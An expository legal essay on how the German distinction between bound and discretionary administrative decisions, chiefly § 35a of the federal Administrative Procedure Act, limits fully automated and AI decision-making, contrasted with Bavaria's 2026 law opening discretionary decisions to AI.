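# Rule-bound and discretionary decisions as a limit on what AI may decide alone

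## Bound and discretionary decisions, and what it means for a machine to decide alone

Public authorities decide who gets a building permit, a pension, a school place or a fine. Administrative law, which governs these decisions, sorts them by how much choice the authority has. In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once a case meets its conditions. In a discretionary decision, the authority may choose whether to act or which of several lawful outcomes to order. Courts have long used this distinction to settle how closely they may review an official's decision.

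Some legislatures now also use the distinction between bound and discretionary decisions to limit automation. Since 2017, Germany's federal statute on administrative procedure has let an authority issue a decision with no human examining the case only where the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (a rare freedom, within limits, to judge for itself whether a vague condition holds). The reasoning is that a machine cannot choose wrongly where the law leaves nothing to choose. But officials also have to find out what happened and judge whether words like "reliable" or "necessary" fit the facts, so a limit that covers only choices may miss the hard part of the job.

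### The parts of a rule

Most rules that authorities apply have two parts. The conditions describe a situation. The consequence lays down what the authority has to do, or is free to do, when that situation exists. Take an invented rule for a town market:

*The authority must grant a stall permit if the applicant is at least 18 and has paid the fee of 60 euros.*

An official who applies the rule finds the facts (a date of birth, a payment), compares them with the conditions, and then turns to the consequence. The word "must" makes the result a bound decision. Real statutes have the same form. *Ermessen und unbestimmter Rechtsbegriff* (Hufen, 2010), a teaching article on discretion and vague terms in German law, cites the Bavarian building code, which requires the authority to grant a building permit if the project conflicts with none of the public-law rules the authority must check.

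Now change one word:

*The authority may grant a stall permit if the applicant is at least 18 and has paid the fee of 60 euros.*

The conditions are as easy to check as before, but an adult with a receipt can no longer count on the permit. The authority now has discretion, and might refuse because the square already has four cheese stalls or because the fire brigade needs that corner. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) defines a discretionary power as one that leaves an authority "some degree of latitude" to choose the most appropriate of several lawful decisions. The entry *Discretionary power (Administrative)* in the glossary of ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts, makes explicit that one of these decisions can be to do nothing. German lawyers have separate names for the choice of whether to act and the choice of which measure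 to take. In Hufen's examples, a Bavarian building authority that finds unlawful construction can stop the work or let it continue, while police faced with a danger can send a person away from a place, forbid them to enter it, or do neither.

Discretion still has legal limits. Hufen gives the example of a municipal official who halts work on an unlawful garage because its owner supports a football club the official dislikes. Halting the work was a lawful option, but the decision is unlawful because the official's reason has nothing to do with building law.

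Go back to "must", and change a condition instead:

*The authority must grant a stall permit if the applicant has paid the fee of 60 euros and is reliable.*

"Reliable" is a vague legal term, a condition that takes judgement to apply to a case. Officials may disagree about whether a trader is reliable if he left rubbish on the square twice last summer, or if he has a nine-year-old conviction for selling short weight. The decision is still bound, because a reliable applicant who has paid must get the permit. When a German authority refuses someone a pub licence for unreliability, Hufen explains, the court examines both whether the authority understood the word correctly and whether the applicant really is unreliable in that sense. In principle the word has one correct reading, and the court makes the final decision on what it is.

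A single rule can require judgement both about whether its condition is met and about which consequence should follow. *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a health authority that inspects fruit vendors. If the inspector finds rotten fruit, the authority must select the best of several responses, which include closing the shop, imposing a fine and publishing the matter in the local newspaper. No statute defines "rotten", so the inspector must use judgement to decide whether the fruit qualifies, and must then also use judgement to choose the response.

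The facts can also be hard to establish. An account shows whether 60 euros arrived, but deciding whether a trader threatened a customer may depend on two witnesses who contradict each other. That is equally hard whether the permit rule says "must" or "may". Even precise conditions can need interpretation. If the rule limits stalls to ten square metres, somebody has to decide whether the awning counts.

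The word "may" in a statute also does not always leave a real choice. In another of Hufen's examples, a police officer finds a baby with signs of heatstroke in a locked car. The statute gives the police a choice of measures, but the child could die while the officer searches for the owner, so breaking into the car is the only lawful course. German lawyers say that discretion has shrunk to zero. The decision is then bound in substance, although this cannot be learned from the text of the statute alone.

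Authorities that handle many similar applications usually write administrative guidelines, which are internal instructions on how officials should use their discretion or interpret a vague legal term. The market office might instruct its staff to refuse a fifth cheese stall, and to treat anyone with two hygiene fines in three years as unreliable. Under the 1980 recommendation, officials should apply such guidelines consistently while taking account of the particular circumstances of each case. If they depart from a guideline to someone's disadvantage, they should tell that person why. Guidelines make the use of discretion more regular, but officials must still exercise it. For example, they must be willing to consider that a trader's two fines were for a fridge that belonged to the previous tenant.

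### The same split in three legal systems

German, French and American lawyers each have a pair of words for the split.

| | Germany | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound decision | *gebundene Entscheidung* | *compétence liée* | ministerial duty |
| Discretion | *Ermessen* | *pouvoir discrétionnaire* | discretionary act |
| Vague legal term | *unbestimmter Rechtsbegriff* | no separate category; a matter of *qualification juridique des faits* (classifying the facts in legal terms) | no fixed label; often "standard", as opposed to "rule" |

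The pairs do not correspond well when a statute uses a vague term. A German lawyer classes the "reliable" version of the stall rule as a bound decision. A ministerial duty, however, is an official act that the law prescribes so exactly that it leaves nothing to judgement, and "reliable" plainly leaves something. Covilla describes American law as having traditionally recognised discretion above all in the interpretation of statutes, which German doctrine regards as a question with one right answer. In French law, according to *Etendue du contrôle juridictionnel* (2021), a text on the scope of court review, judges check a *compétence liée* more strictly than a *pouvoir discrétionnaire*, and the question of how far to check arises only when the authority classifies the facts in legal terms. An official does this when deciding whether a trader counts as reliable. A statute that barred machines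 from "discretionary" decisions would therefore stop different decisions in Germany, France and the United States, even if it were translated word for word.

### Deciding alone

A decision is fully automated when an authority issues it without any human examining the individual case. In decision support, a system prepares or recommends a decision that a human then makes. The Council of Europe's handbook *The Administration and You* (2024) makes the same distinction between procedures that a system supports and procedures that the authority delegates to it completely. It adds that decisions made through such systems should be treated the same as decisions by officials, since nobody can hold a machine to account.

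*Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (Ludwigs and Velling, 2023) describes the usual German model of partial automation, in which an official establishes the facts and a machine applies the rule to them. Under full automation, the software also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts. A system that decides alone therefore takes over every step that can involve judgement, including those that the word "discretion" does not cover, such as establishing the facts.

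A program need not decide every case. It can pass unusual applications to an official, and Ludwigs and Velling note that authorities may do the same with whole categories, such as all requests for a benefit or permit that would be refused. A market office that did this could issue permits automatically at midnight and still leave every refusal to a clerk. This safeguard differs from a ban on automating discretion because it depends on how the outcome affects the applicant.

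The distinction between automated decisions and decision support is clearer on paper than in practice. Wolswinkel (2022), in *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, written for the Council of Europe, calls it somewhat artificial, because officials who lack time or expertise may let a supporting system determine the result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nevertheless relies on this distinction in its rule on automated decisions.

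The kind of machine making the decision also matters. A rule program applies conditions that people wrote in advance. To apply the first stall rule, it compares a date of birth with today's date and checks for the 60 euros, and it always returns the same answer to the same input. It can't apply the word "reliable" until someone replaces it with things the program can check, such as two hygiene fines in three years. The programmers who choose these checks interpret the word for all future applicants at once. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, doesn't need the word replaced. It can process the trader's file, the complaints and the trader's reply, and produce a verdict on reliability with reasons. The verdict may still be wrong, and the reasons may not explain how the model reached it.

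The legal debate formed around rule-based programs. German authorities began to automate mass procedures in finance and social affairs in the 1960s. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report in *Germany* (2026), a survey of automated decisions in German administration, that authorities still mainly use deterministic algorithms, whose steps are fixed in advance. In 2023, Ludwigs and Velling treated self-learning systems as a stage that public administration had not yet reached. They warned that such systems can arrive at solutions nobody expected, and that it is much harder to trace afterwards how they got there.

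### Why lawmakers thought the split suited machines

One reason was predictability. If the law already fixes the outcome for every combination of conditions, programmers can write those conditions into code and anyone can check the result against the statute. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer connect deterministic algorithms with traceable and predictable decisions, and they consider tax law well suited to automation because so much of it is routine. They contrast it with police law, whose measures can severely restrict a person's freedom and require attention to the particular situation. The comparison is sensible, but it concerns routine and severity at least as much as discretion, since tax rules can depend on vague legal terms and police decisions can also be bound.

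Court review supplied another reason for the limit. Article 19(4) of the German constitution guarantees effective legal protection against the executive. The BVerwG's *Scope and limits of the margin of appreciation exercised by administrative judges* (2025), a speech on the Federal Administrative Court's website, explains that courts may therefore correct an authority's reading of the law, its findings of fact and its application of the law to those facts. When the authority has discretion to weigh the circumstances and choose a consequence, courts may look for errors in the weighing but may not substitute their own choice. If a machine wrongly refuses a permit under a "must" rule, a court can redo the whole decision, but under a "may" rule, part of the machine's choice would escape review and no human would ever have made it. Court review also protects only people who sue, and if a program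 repeats one mistake ten thousand times, many of the people affected will not.

The most influential reason in the German debate was justice in the individual case, which Hufen calls the purpose of discretion. Legislators cannot foresee every situation, so they give the authority discretion to respond to the particular case. An authority that overlooks this discretion breaks the law even if its result is permissible. In Hufen's example, a building authority orders a halt to construction and writes in its reasons that it had to. Although the order was within its powers, it is unlawful because the authority never exercised its discretion. A rule program that decides every "may" case by one fixed formula closely resembles that authority. Wolswinkel reports the same worry in the English-language literature, where lawyers say that automation can "fetter" discretion, but also notes growing acceptance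 that consistently applied policies, with exceptions for unusual cases, make administration fairer and more predictable. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer accordingly treat discretion that an authority has bound by its own guidelines as a borderline case of what it may automate.

When the German parliament's finance committee proposed the federal limit in 2016, it argued that exercising discretion and assessing an individual situation both require a human act of will, as Ludwigs and Velling recount. In the 1950s, critics of office automation had objected more broadly that no official decision could come from a machine, since every one needed a human will behind it. The reply, which Ludwigs and Velling find convincing, was that officials exercise their will when they decide to hand a procedure over to the machine. This answers the objection for bound decisions, and it seems to answer it for discretionary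 ones too, because officials who hand over a discretionary procedure have made the same kind of decision. That leaves the committee's claim about individual assessment, which is a claim about what machines can do. Ludwigs and Velling themselves say that automated systems cannot deliver justice in the individual case "at least so far".

These reasons lead to the same answer in the easy cases of the adult with the receipt and the crowded square, but they conflict when the legal term is vague. Full court review is a reason to let a machine apply "reliable", since a judge can correct every error. Predictability and individual justice are reasons not to. In Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's view, for example, applying the condition "prevailing public interest" exceeds the capabilities of algorithms, even though courts review it in full and it leads to a bound decision.

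### What the split would have to track

Nobody designed the distinction between bound and discretionary decisions to limit AI, so we need to ask whether it matches what an authority can safely leave to a machine. Leaving a decision to a machine is safe only if the machine is right often enough, the people affected can learn the grounds for the decision, and someone can correct it if it is wrong.

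Automating a task can go badly even when the task involves little or no discretion. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) recounts how Italy used an algorithm to post teachers to schools under a 2015 recruitment law. The program had to combine each teacher's ranking with their stated preferences, a task that seems well suited to a computer. Some highly ranked teachers were posted very far from home, to schools that were not their first choice, while lower-ranked colleagues got their first choice. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, did not object to algorithms in principle, but it annulled the postings because the program's criteria were not public and no human had meaningfully supervised the process. The case shows that a lack of discretion is not enough to make automation safe, though a correct and open program might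 well have done the job.

Covilla argues that the split is also too restrictive, because it keeps machines away from discretionary decisions they could handle. Deciding which fruit vendors to inspect is discretionary, but it largely involves spotting where trouble is likely, and a system trained on past inspections may do that well. The argument is persuasive for this task, since a poorly chosen inspection takes only an hour of a vendor's time. Covilla would also allow the use of AI to choose the consequence, subject to duties of care and reason-giving and to court review. The inspection example doesn't support going that far. Past records may show where rotten fruit tends to turn up, but whether a particular vendor deserves a fine or the loss of the shop depends on what is proportionate, which can't be determined from what inspectors usually did.

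## Germany's federal rule against automating discretion

§ 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, VwVfG) has been in force since 1 January 2017. According to the German text on the legal reference site Lexmea, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic devices if a legal provision allows this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. An administrative act is a binding official decision in an individual case, such as a permit, a fee notice or a ban.

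The provision came out of a tax reform. In December 2015 the federal government proposed full automation for tax assessments only. According to Ludwigs and Velling, parliament's finance committee added § 35a for the general administration and a parallel rule for the social authorities in May 2016, to speed up procedures and cut costs. The original act of 1976 already allowed partial automation. Authorities could issue decisions "with the help of automatic devices" and omit the hearing of the person affected, the signature and, where the circumstances made them unnecessary, the reasons. The main justification for these exemptions was the limited storage of computers at the time. Ludwigs and Velling think the exemptions also apply to fully automated decisions, although they no longer find the storage argument convincing.

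### A legal provision has to allow it

An authority may fully automate a procedure only if a statute, an ordinance or a bylaw permits it. An administrative guideline is not enough. Where the decisions matter greatly for fundamental rights, parliament itself must give the permission by statute. The requirement also fits Article 22 of the GDPR, which in principle prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data but lets national law make exceptions.

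One reason for leaving the choice to lawmakers is that whenever they change the law behind an automated procedure, somebody has to change the program too, which can take a long time if the software is complex. Under § 35a, lawmakers choose the procedures in which they will accept that delay.

Traffic lights are hard to reconcile with § 35a. German lawyers class a red light as an administrative act, and traffic lights were in use long before 2017 without any provision that expressly allowed full automation. Ludwigs and Velling would exclude such old and harmless devices from § 35a by reading it more narrowly than its wording. Other scholars find the necessary permission in the road traffic rules.

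The Administrative Procedure Act's ban on automating discretion binds the authorities but not parliament, because more specific statutes take precedence over the Act. Parliament could, for example, amend the housing statute to let a machine make discretionary decisions about housing grants, subject only to the constitution and EU law. Ludwigs and Velling therefore attribute to the ban "only" a warning function, which is to remind lawmakers to think carefully before allowing such automation.

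### Two sister provisions with a more open test

Tax and social authorities follow their own procedural codes. § 155(4) of the Tax Code (*Abgabenordnung*) and § 31a of Social Code X took effect on the same day as § 35a. They allow full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case and, unlike § 35a, do not mention discretion.

| | § 35a VwVfG | § 155(4) Tax Code | § 31a Social Code X |
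|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | administrative acts in general | tax assessments and the crediting of deductions and advance payments | administrative acts of the social authorities |
| Further legal provision needed | yes | no | no |
| Limit | no discretion and no margin of appreciation | no reason for an official to handle the case | no reason for an official to handle the case |
| How a case reaches a human | the authority must consider relevant facts from the person affected that the automatic procedure would miss | a risk flag, a random check or an entry by the taxpayer | same duty as under the VwVfG |

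The tax procedure has the most developed ways of moving a case from automatic processing to an official. As Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe it, a risk management system searches returns for anomalies using confidential criteria and passes suspicious ones to an official, and tax office staff select others at random. Taxpayers can also take their return out of the automatic procedure by explaining in a field on the form why a human should look at it. For example, a nurse who isn't sure whether her second flat counts as a work expense can write that in the field, and an official then has to read it.

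According to Ludwigs and Velling, the finance committee explained that reasons for human handling under the social rule were discretion, margins of appreciation, and cases in which automatic devices cannot apply a rule's conditions to the facts. So the committee knew that a machine may fail in applying a rule's conditions as well as in choosing a consequence, but it did not put this into § 35a.

Scholars disagree about which test is better. Among those whom Ludwigs and Velling cite, Schröder prefers the open wording and Bull opposes it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer see an advantage in the open wording's ability to keep up with technical progress. It does have that advantage, but it also lets the authority that wants to automate be the first to judge whether its own machine is good enough. Under the other test, anyone can check whether a provision contains the word "may".

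### What the courts check

§ 35a does not allow full automation of the two kinds of decision that German courts review only to a limited extent. The courts review a rule-bound decision in full, and if an applicant for a permit meets the conditions, they order the authority to grant it.

Under § 40 VwVfG, an authority must use its discretion in line with the purpose of the power and within the statutory limits. Under § 114 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure (*Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung*, VwGO), courts check whether it did. Lawyers usually distinguish three types of error: the authority overlooks that it has a choice, orders something the law does not provide for, or chooses for a reason unrelated to the statute's purpose. When judges find such an error, they normally annul the decision or order the authority to decide again.

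§ 114 also lets an authority add to its considerations during the lawsuit, but only if it weighed the matter when it made the decision. If a rule-based program refused the fifth cheese stall on the market square and no official weighed anything, the authority cannot supply the missing considerations in court.

The courts accept a margin of appreciation only where the statute, at least on a fair reading, grants one, and where there is a good reason for it. They have done so mainly in these groups of cases:

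- marks in examinations, and similar assessments in schools
- appraisals of civil servants by their superiors
- value judgements that a statute assigns to an independent board of experts or of representatives of social groups
- certain forecasts and risk assessments, for example in environmental law and in the regulation of telecommunications

For examinations the reason is practical, since an examiner marks each script against all the others and a judge who sees only one cannot repeat the comparison. The court still checks whether the authority followed the procedure, got the facts right, understood the legal term correctly, kept to generally accepted standards and ignored irrelevant considerations. Since a 1991 ruling of the Federal Constitutional Court, examiners also may not mark an answer wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has backed it with weighty arguments.

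Examination marks are the classic case of a margin of appreciation, yet machines marked multiple-choice papers long before § 35a existed. The judgement in such an exam goes into writing the questions and setting the answer key, so little is left when the scanner runs. Some scholars cited by Ludwigs and Velling want to examine closely whether the machine's marking is the official decision or only prepares it. Either way, when people do the judging in advance and leave only mechanical work, the label "margin of appreciation" poorly describes what the machine does.

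### The unreliable trader

Most vague legal terms carry no margin of appreciation. Courts review them in full, so the wording of § 35a does not exclude them from automation. § 35 of the Trade Regulation Act (*Gewerbeordnung*) shows how much judgement such terms can involve. The authority must prohibit a trade, wholly or in part, if facts show that the trader is unreliable in relation to that trade and the ban is necessary to protect the public or the employees. The word "must" makes a trade ban a bound decision.

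The act does not define "unreliable". Under the settled case law of the Federal Administrative Court, traders are unreliable if the overall impression of their conduct gives no assurance that they will run the business properly in future. Applying this test requires judging a trader's character and predicting their conduct.

A hypothetical roofer owes 38,000 euros in tax and has paid no social insurance contributions for his two employees since last spring. He was also convicted four years ago of withholding such contributions. Last month he agreed an instalment plan with the tax office, and he has made the first payment. No provision sets the amount of tax debt that makes a roofer unreliable. The official has to compare the debt with the size of the business, look at how long it has been growing, decide how much the old conviction still matters, and predict whether the man will keep to the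 plan. A colleague with the same file might well predict the opposite. If the authority bans him and he sues, the judges make the forecast again, using the facts as they stood when the authority took its final decision. Legally, the question has only one right answer, which the judges determine.

Under the same section, the authority may extend the ban to other trades, or to all trades, if the facts justify the assumption that the person is unreliable there too. The word "may" makes this extension discretionary. Read literally, § 35a would therefore not prevent an automated decision that the roofer is unreliable and must close his firm, but it would prevent an automated decision on whether he may open a kiosk instead. Both decisions depend on much the same forecast about him, and losing the firm would probably harm him more.

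None of the known legal provisions on full automation covers trade bans, so an authority could not fully automate them today. But if lawmakers passed a provision that did, it would not conflict with the rule against automating discretion, and lawmakers would not get the warning that rule is supposed to give.

Several scholars would interpret the rule to exclude demanding vague legal terms from automation, even where they carry no margin of appreciation. Ludwigs and Velling report Stelkens's argument that margins of appreciation are excluded less because courts review them less strictly than because vague legal terms are complex. Harbou adds that many provisions without a margin are just as complex. If complexity is the reason for the exclusion, it should cover demanding vague terms too. Siegel and Windoffer tend toward the same view, while Berger, and Schmitz and Prell, are more cautious.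 Ludwigs and Velling reject the extension because neither the wording nor the legislative history supports it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer agree about the history, which they call unfortunate.

Ludwigs and Velling have the better argument about the text of § 35a. The finance committee proposed § 35a in the same document in which it explained the social provision. That explanation dealt with rules too hard for a machine to apply, yet the committee chose a narrower wording for § 35a. Stelkens and Harbou are more convincing about the purpose. If the worry is that machines cannot do justice to an individual, the roofer has as much reason to worry as anyone facing a discretionary decision.

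Ludwigs and Velling regard the dispute as less serious than it sounds because of the third sentence of § 24(1), which parliament passed together with § 35a. It requires an authority that uses automatic devices to consider facts a person raises that matter to the individual case and that the automatic procedure would not establish. In their view, complex decisions usually could not be fully automated, because a human would have to take over the case.

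This safeguard has weaknesses. It depends on the roofer telling the authority about his instalment plan, and the 1976 exemption lets the authority skip the hearing at which he would do so. It also covers only facts, not how they are weighed, so a program that takes the plan into account but gives it too little weight does not trigger the duty. Finally, the duty applies only to facts that the automatic procedure would miss, and the drafters had programs with fixed data fields in mind. A system that can read the roofer's letter misses less, so it would have to hand over fewer cases, regardless of how well it judges the ones it keeps.

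Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars have also identified categories of decisions that are unsuitable for full automation in any event, including those that require balancing interests and those on which other authorities or third parties must be heard. Trade bans might belong to the second category, since the authority should normally consult the local chamber of commerce or crafts before imposing one. That would protect the roofer from a fully automated ban, though for a reason that has little to do with how hard it is to judge reliability.

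### When discretion shrinks

§ 35a also raises the opposite problem of whether a decision counts as bound when the law's wording makes it look discretionary but the authority has little or no choice.

The clearest candidate for an exception is discretion that has shrunk to zero, as with the baby in the overheated car. Ludwigs and Velling list Windoffer as holding that the exclusion still applies. Braun Binder, Djeffal, Guckelberger, Hornung, Siegel and Ziekow hold that it doesn't, at least in principle. Ludwigs and Velling agree with them because the decision is then bound in substance. But they adopt Hornung's restriction that the reduction must follow from administrative guidelines or other reasons that can be stated in general terms. Where it follows from features peculiar to a single case, they consider it technically impossible for now for an algorithm to recognise it. Braun Binder,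 Siegel and Ziekow also have legal objections, while Eifert and Ritgen take a different view.

The restriction makes sense for more than technical reasons. The officer at the car learns that only one course is lawful by weighing the heat, the child's condition and the chances of finding the owner in time, and § 35a reserves that weighing for humans. A machine allowed to act whenever discretion has shrunk to zero in the individual case would have to do the same weighing first to find out whether it was allowed to act.

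Guidelines and settled practice narrow discretion through the constitutional principle of equality. A guideline does not itself bind citizens. But if the market office has refused for three years to admit a fifth cheese stall, it must refuse the next one too, unless it has a reason to treat that case differently or changes its practice for everyone. Lawyers call this self-binding. Under Hornung's restriction, which Ludwigs and Velling accept, a program could apply such a guideline.

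This risks circularity, because the authority writes the guideline itself. If an internal guideline can turn discretion into a bound decision, an authority can remove the obstacle to automation by writing one, and the part of § 35a about discretion would no longer have any effect. The authority would still need a legal provision that permits the automation, which no guideline can replace.

A statute can also prescribe the normal result. German statutes often provide that an authority "should" do something, meaning it must do so in normal cases and has a choice only in unusual ones. Courts read some "may" provisions in a similar way, which lawyers call intended discretion. For example, if the recipient of a subsidy has spent the money on something else, courts expect the authority to claim it back unless the case has special features. Martini and Nink deny that intended discretion allows full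 automation, because somebody has to check each case for unusual features that would require a different result. Ludwigs and Velling find this argument convincing.

It is hard to see the reason for treating guidelines more generously, since an authority bound by its own guidelines must make the same exception for unusual cases. A trader whose two hygiene fines were for the previous tenant's fridge needs the same individual review whether the "two fines" rule is in a guideline or a statute. It would be more consistent to let a machine handle normal cases under both if it can reliably identify the unusual ones and pass them to an official, and under neither if it can't.

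There is no precise test for whether a case is unusual, and where a "should" provision depends on that question, courts review the answer in full. This leads back to the problem of vague legal terms, on which § 35a gives no guidance. The Bundestag's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), an act to reduce bureaucracy in the Interior Ministry's field, combines the two problems in its rules on how the Federal Criminal Police Office vets people who are to work for it. The office judges their trustworthiness by an overall appraisal of each case. "As a rule" a person lacks it if, for example, in the past five years a court has imposed a prison sentence or a fine of at least 60 daily units for an intentional offence. The office weighs other findings, such as an addiction or a risk of blackmail, in the overall appraisal.

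The Bundestag interior committee's report on the act, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), describes the new vetting procedure as "fully digitised". This does not mean fully automated, and the act does not permit leaving the assessment to a machine. Still, the provision is a good test of what a machine could do. A rule program can count the daily units and the years, but it cannot determine whether "as a rule" applies to a candidate whose conviction, four years and eleven months old, was for a sit-in at a coal mine.

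### Little used, and mild consequences

Authorities have made little use of § 35a in its first ten years. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give two practical examples: notices for the broadcasting fee that German households pay, and motor vehicle registration. They also cite permissions for full automation in the statutes on electrical equipment, batteries and the travel expenses of federal staff. Full automation has gone furthest in income tax, where the Tax Code's own provision governs it instead of § 35a.

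It is uncertain how far § 35a itself is to blame for the low use of full automation. Stegmüller, one of its sharpest critics, calls the exclusion of discretion a "massive brake on e-government". Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer also attribute part of the low use to a somewhat restrictive legal framework. But they describe other obstacles to digital administration too: the federal government and the sixteen states choose their own digital strategies, and many Germans distrust the state with their data. § 35a also already allows lawmakers to automate many bound mass decisions that are not yet automated. Decision support has spread faster because German law places few restrictions on it.

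A decision that breaches § 35a still counts as an administrative act. It is usually unlawful but not void, so it stands unless someone challenges it. Hornung would treat it as void only if the breach were especially gross, for instance if an authority automated a plainly unsuitable procedure and the resulting decisions were openly discriminatory.

Scholars disagree on whether the authority can cure the breach afterwards. Ludwigs and Velling class it as a curable procedural error. They cite a 2021 ruling on a broadcasting fee notice in which the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia saw no serious doubt that the decision on the citizen's objection had cured any breach. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think the breach cannot be cured, because the statutory list of curable errors does not mention § 35a and a decision by a human would be a new decision in a new procedure. All four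 accept that the breach may be irrelevant under § 46 VwVfG, which prevents annulment for a procedural error that obviously did not affect the result, but Stelkens disagrees.

Where the authority had discretion, an automated decision also has a substantive defect, because no one exercised that discretion. Ludwigs and Velling regard this defect as incurable, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think it may even make the decision void.

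This means the roofer has a remedy if the forecast about him is wrong, but hardly any if his only complaint is that a machine made it. If an authority automated his ban without legal permission and the court agrees that he is unreliable, the authority can argue that a human would have had to reach the same result, so the breach changed nothing. Only the extension of the ban to other trades would be seriously open to challenge.

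### Federal reform plans

The act that contains the vetting rules also amended the Administrative Procedure Act. The Bundestag passed the new act on 21 May 2026, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, approved it on 12 June. The amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act concern electronic communication, early public participation, electronic evidence and time limits for permits, and leave § 35a unchanged.

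The government wants to extend automation further. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed the federal cabinet's modernisation agenda for promising a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts. The agenda also calls for legislation that makes automation possible, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), the bill behind the May act. Such legislation needs no change to § 35a, because Parliament can bring a decision within the existing limit by replacing "may" with "must", or "reliable" with a list of convictions. The government has been careful in more sensitive fields. A 2026 bill on AI in the migration administration, which the Bundestag has published, leaves the examination of each case and the decision entirely to staff.

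In November 2026 the Interior Ministry's draft to further reform the Administrative Procedure Act became public. Seyfferth (2026), in *BMI plant*, reports that permits would count as granted after three months, that the ministry expects savings of 226 million euros, and that the cabinet was due to deal with the draft on 2 December. The news item *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* (2026) presents the plan as a measure for businesses. It is unclear whether the draft also changes § 35a. In June, the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), a progress report on reforms agreed with the states, announced that the act would introduce the new rule on permits "together with other measures", which it did not name.

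Deemed approval bears on the limit even if § 35a stays the same. Under the present § 42a VwVfG, a permit counts as granted when the authority misses its deadline, but only where a legal provision orders this. The reform is meant to make deemed approval the default. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that a deemed approval involves no act of will by the authority, although the finance committee ruled out automating discretionary decisions because it thought they needed one. § 42a also does not distinguish between bound and discretionary permits. Unless the new act does, an application left unprocessed for three months could be granted without anyone examining it, even where the authority had discretion. § 35a would still forbid a program to examine and grant the same application.

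## Bavaria's 2026 law opening discretionary decisions to AI

On 2 December 2026 the Bavarian parliament passed a law that lets AI make discretionary decisions. The governing parties, the CSU and the Free Voters, voted for it, and the Greens, the SPD and the AfD opposed it. According to the weekly Bayerische Staatszeitung, the law in principle covers every kind of administrative procedure.

Bavaria was free to do this because § 35a VwVfG does not apply to its authorities. A state with its own procedure act uses that act even when its officials apply federal statutes. If the indebted roofer works in Rosenheim, the local authority judges his reliability under the federal Trade Regulation Act but follows Bavarian procedural rules. Other states, including Baden-Württemberg and Hesse, have their own § 35a. Tax offices and social authorities follow their own federal codes in every state, so the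 new law does not affect them.

### Two sentences that never mention discretion

The Fifth Modernisation Act is an omnibus law that also does away with most certified copies and lets owners of some 80,000 small sewage plants have them inspected every six years instead of every four. Two sentences of the bill, Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), which the state government put before parliament in July, concern AI. The sentence in Article 10 of the state's procedure act allows authorities to run procedures by fully automatic devices and to use AI, "subject to other requirements". The sentence in Article 35 allows them to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic devices.

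Neither sentence contains the word "discretion", and the government's written reasons for them don't mention it either. The bill reaches discretionary decisions by omitting § 35a's exclusion of discretion and margins of appreciation. It also omits § 35a's requirement of a further legal provision. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, Florian Herrmann, the minister who heads the State Chancellery, said in the final debate that the law merely makes it possible to put discretionary decisions in the hands of AI as well.

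By July the government knew that discretion was contentious, because Bavaria's administrative judges had complained about it in the consultation. Even so, it left both sentences and the reasons for them unchanged from the draft it had circulated in May. It did edit its reasons elsewhere, for example by deleting a remark in which it conceded that a new rule on neighbours' objections departed from federal law.

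Accounts differ on what the earlier law allowed. The government presented both sentences as clarifications. Article 10 already left procedures free of any fixed form and required them to be simple and quick, and the state's Digital Act already had rules for fully automated procedures. A news agency report of 2 December, published by Antenne Bayern as *Was darf KI?*, describes a bigger change: until now, an official always had to decide when the law left the authority a choice. The government's account is hard to accept in full, because its own reasons link the sentence in Article 35 to Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets national law permit solely automated decisions if that law also protects the people affected. The new sentence would have been unnecessary if Bavarian law had already clearly given such permission.

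Article 10 mentions AI, but Article 35, which covers issuing the decision, refers only to automatic devices. Someone challenging a decision could argue that AI may help with the procedure but may not issue the result. The argument will probably fail, since "automatic devices" is a broad term and Herrmann described the law's purpose so plainly.

### The safeguards in the Digital Act

The phrase "subject to other requirements" refers to limits in other laws, including the constitution and EU law. In its reasons for the law, the government lists three rules of the Bavarian Digital Act that still apply.

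Under Article 5(2), authorities must regularly check the devices they use in fully automated procedures for fitness for purpose, objectivity and economy. These checks concern the system as a whole. They might reveal that a grants program refuses rural applicants unusually often, but they don't help an individual applicant who was wrongly refused.

The same paragraph requires suitable control and legal protection measures wherever an authority uses AI. This could become the most important safeguard, but in its reasons for the law, the government doesn't explain what "suitable" means. One authority might therefore have an official read every refusal, while another might only print a telephone number on the notice.

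Article 12(3) is more definite, allowing immediate enforcement of fully automated decisions only where a statute authorises it. In Germany, a lawsuit against an official order normally suspends the order unless a statute provides otherwise or the authority orders immediate enforcement. If a fully automated decision closed the roofer's firm and he sued, he could usually keep working until the court decided. The rule doesn't help someone who has been refused a permit or a grant, because suspending the refusal doesn't provide the permit or the money.

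Federal law requires authorities to consider facts that an automatic procedure would miss, but the Bavarian version of § 24(1) contains no such duty. It had only two sentences, and the bill adds a third on another subject. When someone applies for a permit, the authority may limit its examination of other people's objections to facts they have stated concretely enough. The general duty to investigate the facts remains, but a neighbour who objects to a new garage without giving concrete facts now has less reason to expect that a person or a program will look into the objection.

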